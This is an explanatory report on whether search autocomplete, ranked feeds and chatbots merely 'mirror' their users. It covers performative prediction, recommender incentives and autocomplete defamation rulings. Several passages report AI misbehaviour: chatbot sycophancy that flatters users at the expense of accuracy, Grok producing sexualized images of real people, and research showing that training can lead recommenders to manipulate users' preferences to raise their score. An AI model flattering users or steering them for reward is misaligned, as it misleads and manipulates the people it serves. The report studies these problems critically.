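# When the claim that a system merely mirrors its users stops being true

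## What does a company claim when it says its system only reflects its users?

Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots build their output from material that other people supply, such as past searches, posts, web pages and typed requests. When the output is false, hateful or dangerous, the operator (the company that builds or runs the system) has often answered that the system only reflects what people put in. This answer, which this report calls the mirror claim, is usually meant to show that the operator is not responsible. Companies have made it in newspaper columns, on social media and in court.

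Companies have made versions of this claim for at least fourteen years. In March 2012, after a Tokyo court ordered Google to delete search suggestions that tied a man's name to crimes, a spokesman replied that all the phrases autocomplete offers "have been typed previously by other Google users", according to the news agency AFP's report *Google mulls Japan court order to tweak auto-complete* (2012). In July 2020 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote in *Facebook Does Not Benefit from Hate* that platforms like Facebook "hold up a mirror to society". On January 14, 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote that Grok generates images "only according to user requests". The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported his remark while several governments were investigating the chatbot. In June 2026, after a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews,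 the AI-written summaries shown to search users, the company said that they "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

These speakers differ on what their systems reflect. Musk means a single person's request. Google in 2012 meant the behaviour of many people, as recorded in its search logs. Clegg's claim was similar but looser, since by "society" he meant the 3 billion people who use Facebook's apps each month and whatever they post. For AI Overviews, what is reflected is the text of the web, whose writers may not use the product.

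What a company says its system reflects matters because it determines who else could be responsible for the output. A user who makes a request chooses the words and can roughly foresee the result, so some of the responsibility can pass to that user. But the request expresses only that user's wishes. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that users asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and those women and children had not asked for this.

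When a system reflects a crowd, it is hard to find anyone who can take over responsibility from the company. In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, the philosophers Miller and Record consider who might be responsible for autocomplete suggestions. A group can answer for its conduct only if it has some internal structure and cohesion, and people who typed the same words have neither. They cannot see the combined effect of their searches, let alone coordinate a response. Nor can each searcher be assigned a share of the blame, since someone may type a prejudiced question to find out who believes such things. Miller and Record make an exception for organised campaigns to plant a suggestion. Readers can learn from a suggestion that many people typed, but not from a lone request, what others wonder about, including things that few would say aloud.

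Web pages have authors, and an ordinary list of search results leads the reader, or the injured party's lawyer, directly to them. A summary does the same only when its claims appear on the linked pages, and the Munich court found accusations in the overviews that were not on any linked page.

### The fact and the conclusion

A company that says its system only reflects its users is claiming that the output depends on the input. This is usually true, but it doesn't show that the company isn't responsible for the output. A tax calculator's output depends on the figures its user enters, but a firm that sold one with the wrong tax rates would still be responsible for the errors those rates caused. To escape responsibility, the company would also have to show that it contributed nothing to the output, or that its contribution was of a kind for which nobody should be held accountable.

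The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over what happened; must know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences; and must be free to act otherwise. The claim that a system only mirrors its users would clear its operator of responsibility if the system's dependence on user input meant that one of these conditions failed.

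The claim that a system only reflects its users does little to show that the company lacks control over the results. People typed the phrase, but the rule that selected it as a suggestion is also a cause. The company has a better defense when it says it did not know. It handles too many searches to foresee every suggestion, and it seems harsh to blame it for one that nobody has pointed out. But it loses that defense once someone complains, as the man in Tokyo had.

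In its 2012 statement, Google also said that it "does not determine these terms manually", a separate argument that is easily confused with the mirror claim. According to the man's lawyer, Google had told him that there was no intrusion on his privacy because a computer compiled the results. Automation is a good reply to a charge of malice, since no employee chose to accuse him, but a weak reply to a charge of negligence, because employees wrote the rules the software followed.

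Miller and Record would go further. In their view, people are obliged to do only what is practicable, but once a check becomes feasible, it tends to become part of the minimum expected of them. They place most of the responsibility on the search provider because it can see the aggregate and change the rules, while searchers can do neither. An operator could fairly object that on this principle it owes more as its tools improve. It would then have to explain why the people harmed by the output should bear the burden instead.

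The companies' own words make it hard to defend the strongest version of the missing premise, that the operator has no influence on the output. Musk repeated on the same occasion that xAI had programmed Grok to refuse illegal requests. By 2012 Google was already keeping pornography, piracy and violence out of its suggestions, as Search Engine Journal's *Court Orders Google Autocomplete Changes* pointed out at the time. Clegg did not draw the conclusion, and wrote in the next sentence that the mirror "puts a big responsibility" on social media companies to decide what content is acceptable. These examples show that operators have control, though not that they must answer for everything they fail to catch. The argument is then about what the operator chose and what difference the choice made.

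### Where the operator chooses

Autocomplete starts from a log of past searches. As a person types, the software looks up common and trending queries that match the letters so far and offers a short list of completions. Google's public explanation of the feature describes several adjustments. Someone who types "driving test" in California gets different completions from someone in Ontario. If a basketball team has just beaten a rival, searches about that game may displace more common searches about the team. For a long and unusual query, the software may stop matching the whole and complete only the last few words. It also withholds some phrases, including offensive ones about named people (a policy that dates from 2016) and rumours after a news event on which little reliable material exists. So Google decides how much recency and location count against frequency, and which phrases never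 appear. Past searches are also no longer the only input. According to Google's current help page, predictions of single words and phrases also draw on "word patterns found across the web". In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced AI-written suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete", so the 2012 statement no longer covers everything the search box suggests.

A ranked feed has to put posts in order, and for that it needs a number for each post. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, the company's description of its short-video feed, sets out the steps. The system gathers videos that the user might like, including many from strangers; a light model cuts these to somewhere between 10 and 100; heavier models predict what the user would do with each one, such as watch to the end, like it, skip it or hide it; and the system turns the predictions into a score and sorts by it. Most of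 these predictions concern engagement, the measured use of a product: clicks, replies, time spent, return visits. On the social network X, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, the published description of its feed, the score is a weighted combination of predicted engagements. In symbols,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted chance of some action and each w is the weight that the operator gives to it. Take an invented case with two actions. Post A has a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply; post B has 10% of each. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.32 and B 0.20, and A goes on top. If a reply counts as much as five likes, A scores 0.40 and B 0.60, and the order flips. No user has done anything differently.

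The weights express the feed's objective, the quantity that an operator trains or tunes a system to increase. User behaviour cannot determine the objective, because different kinds of behaviour conflict. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained on likes and watch time tended to favour videos with high short-term value and miss what it calls true interests. Meta added a one-question survey to the feed, asking viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Its earlier rules for guessing interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, and Meta now uses its score in the ranking. Watch time and survey answers both come from users, so a company could claim that a feed based on either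 reflects its users. Some inputs do not come from users at all. Instagram's recommendations rely partly on a prediction of how informative a post is, and according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, the only signal for that prediction comes from a language model.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer first trains the model on a vast body of writing (books, essays, blog posts, social media) until it reproduces the patterns that link words, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor explained to New Humanist in 2024. More training then teaches it to follow instructions and meet people's expectations, which distinguishes a chatbot's model from one with only the first kind of training, according to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). Much of this later training relies on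 an approval signal, which is any record of users or raters liking an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a preference between two answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the model to produce the answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. When someone types a request, the chatbot works from that request and whatever the operator has added, which may include standing instructions, a stored profile of the user or pages fetched from the web. By then the operator has decided which writing to train on, whose approval to collect, how hard to pursue it, what to remember about the user and what to refuse.

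A chatbot's answer therefore depends partly on each of the three originals: the web, the many people whose ratings shaped the chatbot (who may be paid contractors rather than users), and the person asking. Musk's statement about Grok mentions only the person asking.

### Critics who use the same image

People who want to hold operators to account also use the mirror metaphor. Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) argues that AI systems made from human data reproduce humanity's past, with its errors and biases, at a time when people need something new. A company could agree with this, but in an interview for *Nonprofit Quarterly* (Gordon and Vallor, 2024), Vallor adds that "there is no neutral algorithm". She says that somebody manufactures every mirror, and that the coating on the glass determines what it magnifies or distorts, as the algorithm does for data. A mirror also reflects only the light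 that reaches it, and the training data over-represent men, English speakers and the wealthy.

Two of Vallor's examples in that interview show why a faithful reflection may be no defence. Amazon built a hiring tool from records of its earlier hiring, and the tool marked down an applicant for having been president of a women's chess club. It had picked up the old bias accurately, and Amazon scrapped it for that reason. In the other case, the makers of an American hospital system used expected spending on a patient as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Since American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, the system moved White patients ahead of Black patients who were sicker. The spending figures may have been perfectly correct. The mistake lay in the objective. (Vallor also held in 2024 that such systems cannot reason and only return familiar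 patterns. Later models have made that hard to maintain, but the argument about manufacture does not depend on it.)

Researchers who study chatbots use the image of a mirror to describe a fault that developers ought to fix. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) describe it as "excessive mirroring behaviors" in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. When OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the complaint, according to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), was that the model had been "uncritically mirroring user sentiments".

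Jain and colleagues find that the amount of mirroring varies with the product. They collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then had several models give personal advice with and without that history. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a stored profile of the user, its over-agreeable answers rose by 45%, while OpenAI's GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

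That last result raises doubt about whether a sycophantic chatbot reflects the user specifically. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deference to the user is one case of a general tendency of models to revise their answers to fit whatever information they are given. Models adopted the same claims in a similar way when the prompt attributed them to someone else, and when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. If that is right, a chatbot reflects the text it is given, only part of which the user wrote.

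## What would have to be true for a system to be a mirror?

Almost any computer system depends on its input, so an operator who calls a system a mirror has to mean something stricter. Four conditions would together make the description true, and someone with enough access to the system could test each by changing one thing and checking whether another changes.

1. The output depends only on the thing that the operator says the system reflects. A tester holds that thing fixed, whether it is a request, a search log or a stated wish, and varies everything else, such as the advertisers or the time of day. The output should not move. Call this the input condition.
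2. The output stays the same when the operator changes the objective and the input does not change. This is the objective condition.
3. The system does not choose the output for its predicted effect on the viewer. A tester alters the forecast of how the viewer will react, and nothing else, and again the output should not move. This is the selection condition.
4. The system does not change the thing it reflects. A tester compares people who use the system with similar people who, by lot, do not. This is the influence condition.

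The objective condition is technically part of the input condition, which covers everything other than the input, including the objective. It gets its own test because users have no control over the objective, so any difference it makes comes from the operator.

### Copying and optimizing

In symbols, a mirror computes

y = f(x)

where x is the thing reflected, y is the output, and f is a fixed rule for turning one into the other. An optimizer computes

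y = the y′ that maximizes E[ R(u(y′)) | x ]

Here y′ is any output the system could give, and u(y′) is the user's response to it, such as a click or a rating. R is the number the operator's objective assigns to that response. E[… | x] is the expected value, which is the average over the user's possible responses, weighted by how likely each one is given x. The formula therefore uses x only as evidence about how the user will react.

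An optimizer is also a function of x, as a company could point out. Once the operator has chosen an R and a model that predicts u, each x leads to one y (ties aside), so the whole procedure can be written as f(x). But f then contains the operator's objective and a forecast of the user's behaviour, so the objective and selection conditions have to apply to what f contains.

### A feed with two kinds of post

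Suppose a user wants a feed of 80% calm posts and 20% angry ones, and clicks on 5% of the calm posts and 8% of the angry ones they see. A mirror would show that mix, which would get 5.6 clicks per 100 posts (4 from the calm posts and 1.6 from the angry ones). A feed of only angry posts would get 8, so a system that maximizes clicks would show the user only angry posts.

Now suppose the operator tunes the feed to a satisfaction rating instead, and this user rates calm posts 0.7 on average and angry ones 0.4. The user's wishes and habits are the same, but the feed now shows only calm posts.

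| Feed | Clicks per 100 posts | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 80 calm, 20 angry (as requested) | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| All angry | 8 | 0.40 |
| All calm | 5 | 0.70 |

Neither objective gives the user the mix they asked for. If a is the share of angry posts, clicks per 100 posts are 5 + 3a and average satisfaction is 0.7 − 0.3a. Neither formula includes the 20% the user asked for, and both are linear, so clicks are highest when every post is angry and satisfaction is highest when none are.

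Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, raised the same worry about films. Someone who watches romance 70% of the time and action 30% may get only romance from a system that maximizes accuracy, because romance is the more likely choice for every slot on the list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that this depends on what the objective measures. Suppose the user will watch one film tonight, is in the mood for only one of the genres, and benefits only from the best film of that genre on the list. Each extra romance adds less than the one before, because it helps only if it is better than all the other romances. Under these assumptions, the best list is about 70% romance and 30% action. An optimizer can therefore return the user's own mix if the operator chooses an objective that rewards it.

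Now suppose that the user's wishes, fixed until now, move a tenth of the way each week towards what the feed shows, and that the feed shows only angry posts because they earn the most clicks. The share of angry posts the user wants rises from 20% to 28% in the first week (a tenth of the remaining 80 points) and to 35.2% in the second. After t weeks it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ, which passes one half in the fifth week. A survey at that point would correctly find that the user wants mostly angry posts. If the feed had shown the requested mix from the start, the share would have stayed at 20%.

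### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of cases like this one. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. The developer picks the model with the smallest average error on past data and expects future data to look similar. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use, and the error that counts is

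PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case (a person's characteristics together with the outcome), ℓ is the model's error on that case, and PR is what they call the performative risk. The model's settings now appear twice. A developer can lower the risk by predicting people better, or by using a model whose effects make people easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two routes learning and steering.

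Once a model affects its data, "the best model" can mean two things. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, which can be replaced with a click on a video. Suppose a user would click 70% of the time if the forecast had no effect. The forecast also determines how prominently the video appears, so each percentage point above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of a click. A forecast of 70% then produces clicks 75% of the time. The operator retrains and forecasts 75%, which produces 76.25%, and after a few more rounds the process settles at about 76.7%, where the forecast matches the outcome. This is the stable model, and the operator can't recover the original 70% from its data.

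A forecast of 90% would do better still, with an average squared error of 0.170 against 0.179. It is too high, because the user then clicks only 80% of the time. But an event with an 80% chance is less uncertain than one with a 76.7% chance, and in this example the added predictability reduces the error by more than the overshoot increases it. Even an operator whose only aim is accuracy therefore has a reason to steer the user.

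The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how fast the slope of the error can change, and γ how steeply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining reduces the distance to a single stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value (a quarter, in the click example). They also show that all three assumptions are needed. For example, if every forecast of one half or more makes the outcome 0, and every lower forecast makes it 1, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

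These theorems are about models and data, and don't establish how strongly real people respond. The paper's simulation used real credit records, but a formula supplied the applicants' reactions. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. The user whose wishes drift from week to week doesn't fit that assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the theory to data that depend on every model used so far, such as data from music playlists that influence what people listen to later.

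Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A close match between a feed and its users' current wishes is therefore poor evidence that the feed only reflects them. Perdomo (2025) generalizes this point in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that, however forecasts affect outcomes, a forecaster can always use a practical amount of data and computing to find forecasts that agree with those outcomes on average, both overall and within each of many chosen groups. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that forecasts don't change people's recorded characteristics, and the forecaster may have to pick forecasts partly at random. Someone who looked only at the resulting data might conclude that the system is "just a great predictor".

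Such forecasts can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, any forecast up to 50% makes an event one percentage point more likely than forecast, and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely. A forecaster who stays near 50% matches how often the event happens almost perfectly but tells people nothing. A forecast of 0% would cut the chance of the event to 1%, so it would nearly always be right. To find out whether a system reflects or shapes its users, a tester needs to know what the users would have done without it, so the influence condition requires a comparison group.

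### When a system gains by changing its users

A feed can change its users without raising its own score. In the invented feed, the drift towards anger brings no extra clicks, because the click rates stay at 5% and 8% throughout. If the user clicked on a larger share of angry posts as they came to want them, the drift would raise the score, and training might then favour whatever caused the drift.

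Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a system to change its own inputs, such as the users it serves. They start with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving some away so that the rest are easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn that behaviour and revealed if it would, and none of these definitions requires the system to have a plan.

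Krueger and colleagues then built very small tests in which only a revealed incentive could explain a wrong answer. In one, a model predicts two numbers that scatter around zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them removes the scatter from the other at the next step, so an error now makes later forecasts more accurate. Models that learned in the usual way, from one step at a time, almost never made the error. The researchers next added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make the error, because copies that had made their later forecasts easier scored well when they were compared. In another test, where each reward depended partly on the previous move, a common method with no competition between copies also failed in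 three runs out of five.

The paper's last experiment simulated a news site where users always became more interested in the topic at the top of the page, and types of user who liked the top article came back more often. Because these shifts were built in, the experiment can't show that news feeds change people, but it does show that the training method matters. With the same score and simulated users, models trained with population-based training became accurate faster and shifted users' interests further than models trained without it. The extra shift appeared only in models that were right more than 60% of the time. A remedy that moved each model between separate copies of its surroundings, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the small tests but not on the news site.

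The objective condition is incomplete, because an operator can make a system steer people more by training it differently, even if the objective and the users stay the same. A tester who changes only the objective would miss this.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such incentives before anyone trains a system. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It includes the system's decision, the quantity that the system maximizes, and whatever lies between them. For a recommender, part of the diagram might be

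posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable if, and only if, a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the quantity being maximized. "Allows" means that the incentive exists under at least some numerical relationships between the variables. In this diagram, such a chain runs through the user's opinions, so the best strategy may work partly by changing them. For example, a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

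They also suggest a fix, in which the operator rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made before seeing any of the posts. A change in the user's opinions would then no longer affect the score. The separate model has to describe the original user, which the operator might achieve by training it on posts offered one at a time.

The theorem covers systems that make a single decision (which can be the choice of a whole strategy), and it requires the designer to know what causes what. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or account for side effects. A repaired feed would have no incentive to change the user's opinions, but it would still choose posts for the clicks they are likely to attract, and those posts could still change the user's opinions. It would therefore fail the selection condition for clicks and might also fail the influence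 condition.

The incentive is clearest when an operator trains a recommender for results over months rather than for the next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a recommender trained this way has a direct incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The paper proposes that designers estimate the shift from records of past use before they release the system. So far, the evidence that this method works comes from simulated users.

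### Can any system pass?

One objection is that no feed can meet the conditions. If a user's friends have written three hundred posts and the screen holds ten, something has to decide which ten appear. On this view, we learn nothing about a particular feed from the fact that it fails.

No feed passes the input condition perfectly, but a system can select without predicting anyone's reaction. A feed that puts the newest posts first uses only the time of posting, so it would give the same list whether the user was likely to be delighted or furious. Some working systems also come close to the mirror in the invented example. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field that grew out of Steck's worry, describes methods that match the mix of genres in a list to the mix in the user's history, so that 70 romances and 30 action films in the past lead to a list in about the same proportions.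 Such a system reflects the proportions but optimizes within them, and the operator must still decide which romances to show and whether to count films from years ago that may no longer match the user's taste.

A simple rule also may not show how it was chosen. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes a firm that fits its model to past data from one that chooses between models by experiment, showing each version to some of its users and comparing the results. If an operator adopts the newest-first feed because people in the trial stayed longer, it has chosen the rule for its effect on them, even though the rule contains no forecast. A tester would have to examine how the operator chose the rule as well as what the rule does.

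The other objection is that even if optimizers are not mirrors, users may have little reason to want a mirror. People often misjudge what they will enjoy. A system with data on what millions of similar people enjoyed may serve a user better than one that reflects the user's own request, and would then match what the user wants more closely.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) directly tests part of this with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked its members in 2023 and 2024 how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, a member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The site's own predictions reached 0.34, and recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings reached between 0.54 and 0.59. Members correctly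 predicted which of two films they would rate higher 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, a gap small enough to be chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

So the objection holds where the data are rich, and much less well elsewhere. The sample is also narrow. It comes from 26,020 guesses, most of which were never followed by a rating, and people tend to watch films they already expect to like. Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so a company could reasonably say that it has to infer what people want because they seldom answer when asked. The best forecasts in the study combined both sources. Adding the member's guess to all the information available to the machines reduced the squared error by 26%.

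Even a complete victory for the machines would not rescue the mirror claim. An operator who says "our system finds what you will enjoy better than you could" is claiming to have selected the output for its effect on the user. That may be a good service, but its defence rests on the objective and on how well the system pursues it, and the operator chose both. (Which of a person's preferences such a system ought to serve is a separate matter.)

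### Degrees of failure, and which ones count

All four conditions are matters of degree. Even a bathroom mirror slightly fails the influence condition, since people comb their hair after looking in it. One proposed measure of influence is a firm's performative power, which Hardt and colleagues define as the largest average change in its users that the firm could cause by any action available to it. A firm with no such power can only learn what people already do. In their simplified market, a monopoly has the most power, and two rivals with interchangeable services have none.

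Hardt and Mendler-Dünner roughly estimate Google's power over the traffic of a competing price-comparison site. In online experiments, moving a top search result down the page reduced its clicks by as much as 66%. They assume that the loss is a fifth smaller for a result in second place and use the smaller figure throughout. They also assume that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and that the site held one of the top two places for 70% of those visits. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Several of these inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows how someone could quantify influence.

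*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting the change itself, with one cap on how far a system may move a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total. Both are measured against how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. The invented feed moves its user by 8 percentage points in the first week, so a weekly cap of 5 would rule it out. However, the baseline is hard to choose. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) also objects that people welcome some of the changes recommenders cause, such as a new taste in music. A limit based only on size would treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

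Failing the input condition bears on responsibility when something the operator added caused the harm. It usually matters little, since a spam filter or a language setting adds something that nobody asked for but harms no one.

If a system fails the objective condition, its operator had control over the result. If optimising for satisfaction ratings would have given the same user calm posts, the operator can't claim that the user's behaviour forced it to serve angry ones. A critic would still have to show that the operator knew, or should have found out, what optimising for clicks would do.

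The selection condition affects what the operator can know, because a system that picks posts for their predicted effect produces a forecast that the operator can read. However, the forecast may cover only clicks, not the user's mood or opinions. Choosing an output for its effect can also be proper. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning in a car, which works only if it changes what the driver does. An operator is most clearly responsible for the effects it selected for, and next for side effects it could have foreseen.

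Failing the influence condition weakens a company's defence that it merely supplies what people demand. In the fifth week, the operator of the angry feed can truthfully say that its user wants angry posts, but this isn't an independent reason for showing them, because the feed produced most of that wish. How much the operator is to blame depends on how large the change was, whether the user would have welcomed it, and whether the operator could have measured it. An operator that already runs experiments to count users' clicks could usually have used the same experiments to measure the change.

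## Does search autocomplete only repeat what people type?

The mirror claim looks strongest for autocomplete because its suggestions draw on what other people have typed. Google's 2012 statement that users had already typed every phrase it suggested may well have been accurate. But users can supply a phrase without determining its place on the list, and a searcher sees only the few phrases that make the list.

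### From the log to the list

*Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* (Block, Kidambi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual autocomplete design. The software picks a manageable set of candidates from a store of 100,000 to 100 million phrases, ranks them by popularity, context and other measures, and shows the top few. It has about a tenth of a second to do this, so no employee can review a list before the user sees it.

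At each step users supply something and the operator decides something.

| Step | What users supply | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Log past searches | The phrases, and how often people type them | How far back the log reaches and which searches count |
| Find candidates | The letters typed so far | How loosely a phrase may match them |
| Rank | Popularity, and the searcher's location and language | How much recency, location and language count against popularity |
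| Remove | Complaints | Which kinds of phrase never appear |

The only part of autocomplete that simply copies users is the counting of their searches. Suppose that 10,000 people searched for a singer's name with "tickets" over the past year, and 300 searched for it with "arrest" in the past hour. If the operator ranks by the year's total, "tickets" comes first. If it ranks by the past hour, "arrest" does, because ticket searches average only one or two an hour. Both lists come from what people typed, and neither is more faithful to it. Rules for removing suggestions do make the list less faithful, mostly to the benefit of the people named in it.

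### What happens once a phrase is on the list

A search log reflects autocomplete's suggestions as well as people's own curiosity, because some people accept the suggestions. In an invented example, a man's name attracts 1,000 searches a day, and 30 of the searchers (3%) add the word "fraud" without any prompting. The search engine then begins to suggest the word, and a tenth of the other 970 accept it, perhaps only out of curiosity. That adds 97 searches that include "fraud", bringing the total to 127 a day, or 12.7%.

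In symbols, if p is the share who add the word unprompted and a is the share of the others who accept the suggestion,

logged share = p + a(1 − p)

As long as autocomplete shows the suggestion, the logged share can't fall below a. Even if everyone stopped associating this man with fraud, 10% of the logged searches for him would still include it.

Now suppose that the operator suggests any word that appears in at least 5% of searches for a name. At 3%, "fraud" isn't suggested. Then a hostile article doubles the unprompted share to 6% for a day, and the suggestion appears. The next day the unprompted share falls back to 3%, but the logged share, which includes prompted searches, is 12.7%, so the suggestion stays. If the article had never run, the same searchers with the same interests would have produced a list without "fraud". This is a performative prediction in Perdomo and colleagues' sense,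 and the lists with and without "fraud" are both stable.

The feedback loop doesn't keep amplifying searches indefinitely by itself, because the acceptance rate in this example is fixed. Searches could increase further if a popular phrase moved up the list and more people accepted it there. At an acceptance rate of one fifth, the log would contain 224 searches a day.

In this example, the operator can still truthfully say that users typed the phrase, but 97 of the 127 did so only after the search engine suggested it, so anyone who uses the log to measure public suspicion will overestimate that suspicion about fourfold.

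The operator could try to correct for this by ignoring every search that began with an accepted suggestion. That would overcorrect, because some people who meant to type "fraud" anyway will click on the suggestion to save time. If 24 of the original 30 do so, the corrected log shows 6 searches instead of 30. A better method is to hide the suggestion from one search in ten, chosen at random. That gives 3,000 unprompted searches a month, of which about 90 would contain the word, enough to distinguish 3% from 12.7%. The man can photograph the suggestion, but only the operator can run this test to find out what people would have typed without it.

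### Google's defence in court

When people sued over autocomplete suggestions, Google usually argued that other users had supplied the words and that a program had selected them without any employee's involvement. In September 2010 a Paris court rejected this defense in the case of a man whose name Google completed with words such as "rapist" and "satanist". The judges reasoned that algorithms are products of human minds before they are put to use, and awarded him a symbolic euro. In March 2011 a Milan court ordered Google to stop suggesting "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (swindler) beside a businessman's name. It treated the suggestions as Google's own product rather than other people's content that Google merely stored.

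The defence has also succeeded. In February 2013 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, ruled for Google over the suggestion "escroc" (crook) beside the name of an insurance company. The claim was for insult, which depends on intention, and the court held that Google had none because the process was purely automatic. In Japan, the man who had won the 2012 order against Google later lost on appeal.

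In two other cases, courts decided only whether the claim could go ahead. In Hong Kong in 2014, a judge let Albert Yeung, an entertainment tycoon, sue over suggestions that tied his name to triads (criminal societies), because he had a good arguable case that Google had published them. Australia's High Court held in 2018 that suggestions and search results linking Michael Trkulja to Melbourne's underworld could be defamatory, and allowed a trial. Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, had already won at trial in 2015. The South Australian judge held Google responsible for search results, and for a suggestion that called her a "psychic stalker", because Google had left them up after she complained.

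### The German judgment of 2013

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), examined the defence step by step in *Google “Autocomplete”*, decided on May 14, 2013. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and its founder, referred to as R.S. In May 2010, R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had nothing to do with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result connected him with either. He quickly obtained an interim order, and the suggestions disappeared after Google's German contact received it. Google would not accept the order as final, so the claimants sued for a permanent ban and their legal costs, and R.S. also asked for compensation.

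Two Cologne courts dismissed the case, and the second accepted the mirror claim almost in full. It reasoned that a sensible average user would take a suggestion to mean only that earlier users had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared in pages Google linked to. The court considered this true, so R.S. had to put up with it. The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understood the suggestions and asked for an expert poll, but the judges thought a poll unnecessary because they were part of the audience themselves.

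The BGH disagreed about what users understand, and argued from the feature's purpose. Google designs suggestions to be helpful because it wants to attract users, who are also an audience for its business customers. It offers the most frequent combinations because it expects them to help, and they help because they often reflect a real connection between the terms. A user who has learned this from experience will expect a connection between R.S. and fraud, or at least think one possible. The average reader may not have a precise criminal offence in mind, but will understand "fraud" to mean that someone took dishonest advantage of other people. On this reading, the suggestion amounted to a statement that R.S. had something to do with fraud, which the court had to assume was false for the purposes of the appeal.

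The step from "users think a connection possible" to "Google states that there is one" is quick, and someone could reasonably side with Cologne here, because a person who sees "R.S. fraud" may conclude only that others have wondered. But the feedback loop also weakens Cologne's reading. If the phrase is popular partly because Google suggested it, even the modest message that people search for this on their own is partly wrong. The BGH did not discuss that possibility.

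The court then held that the suggestion was Google's own content, because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed users' behaviour and formed the connection. Google therefore could not use the legal protection for services that store or pass on other people's information. The entry *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12* in WILMap, a Stanford database of such rulings, describes the feature as creating new data out of users' behaviour.

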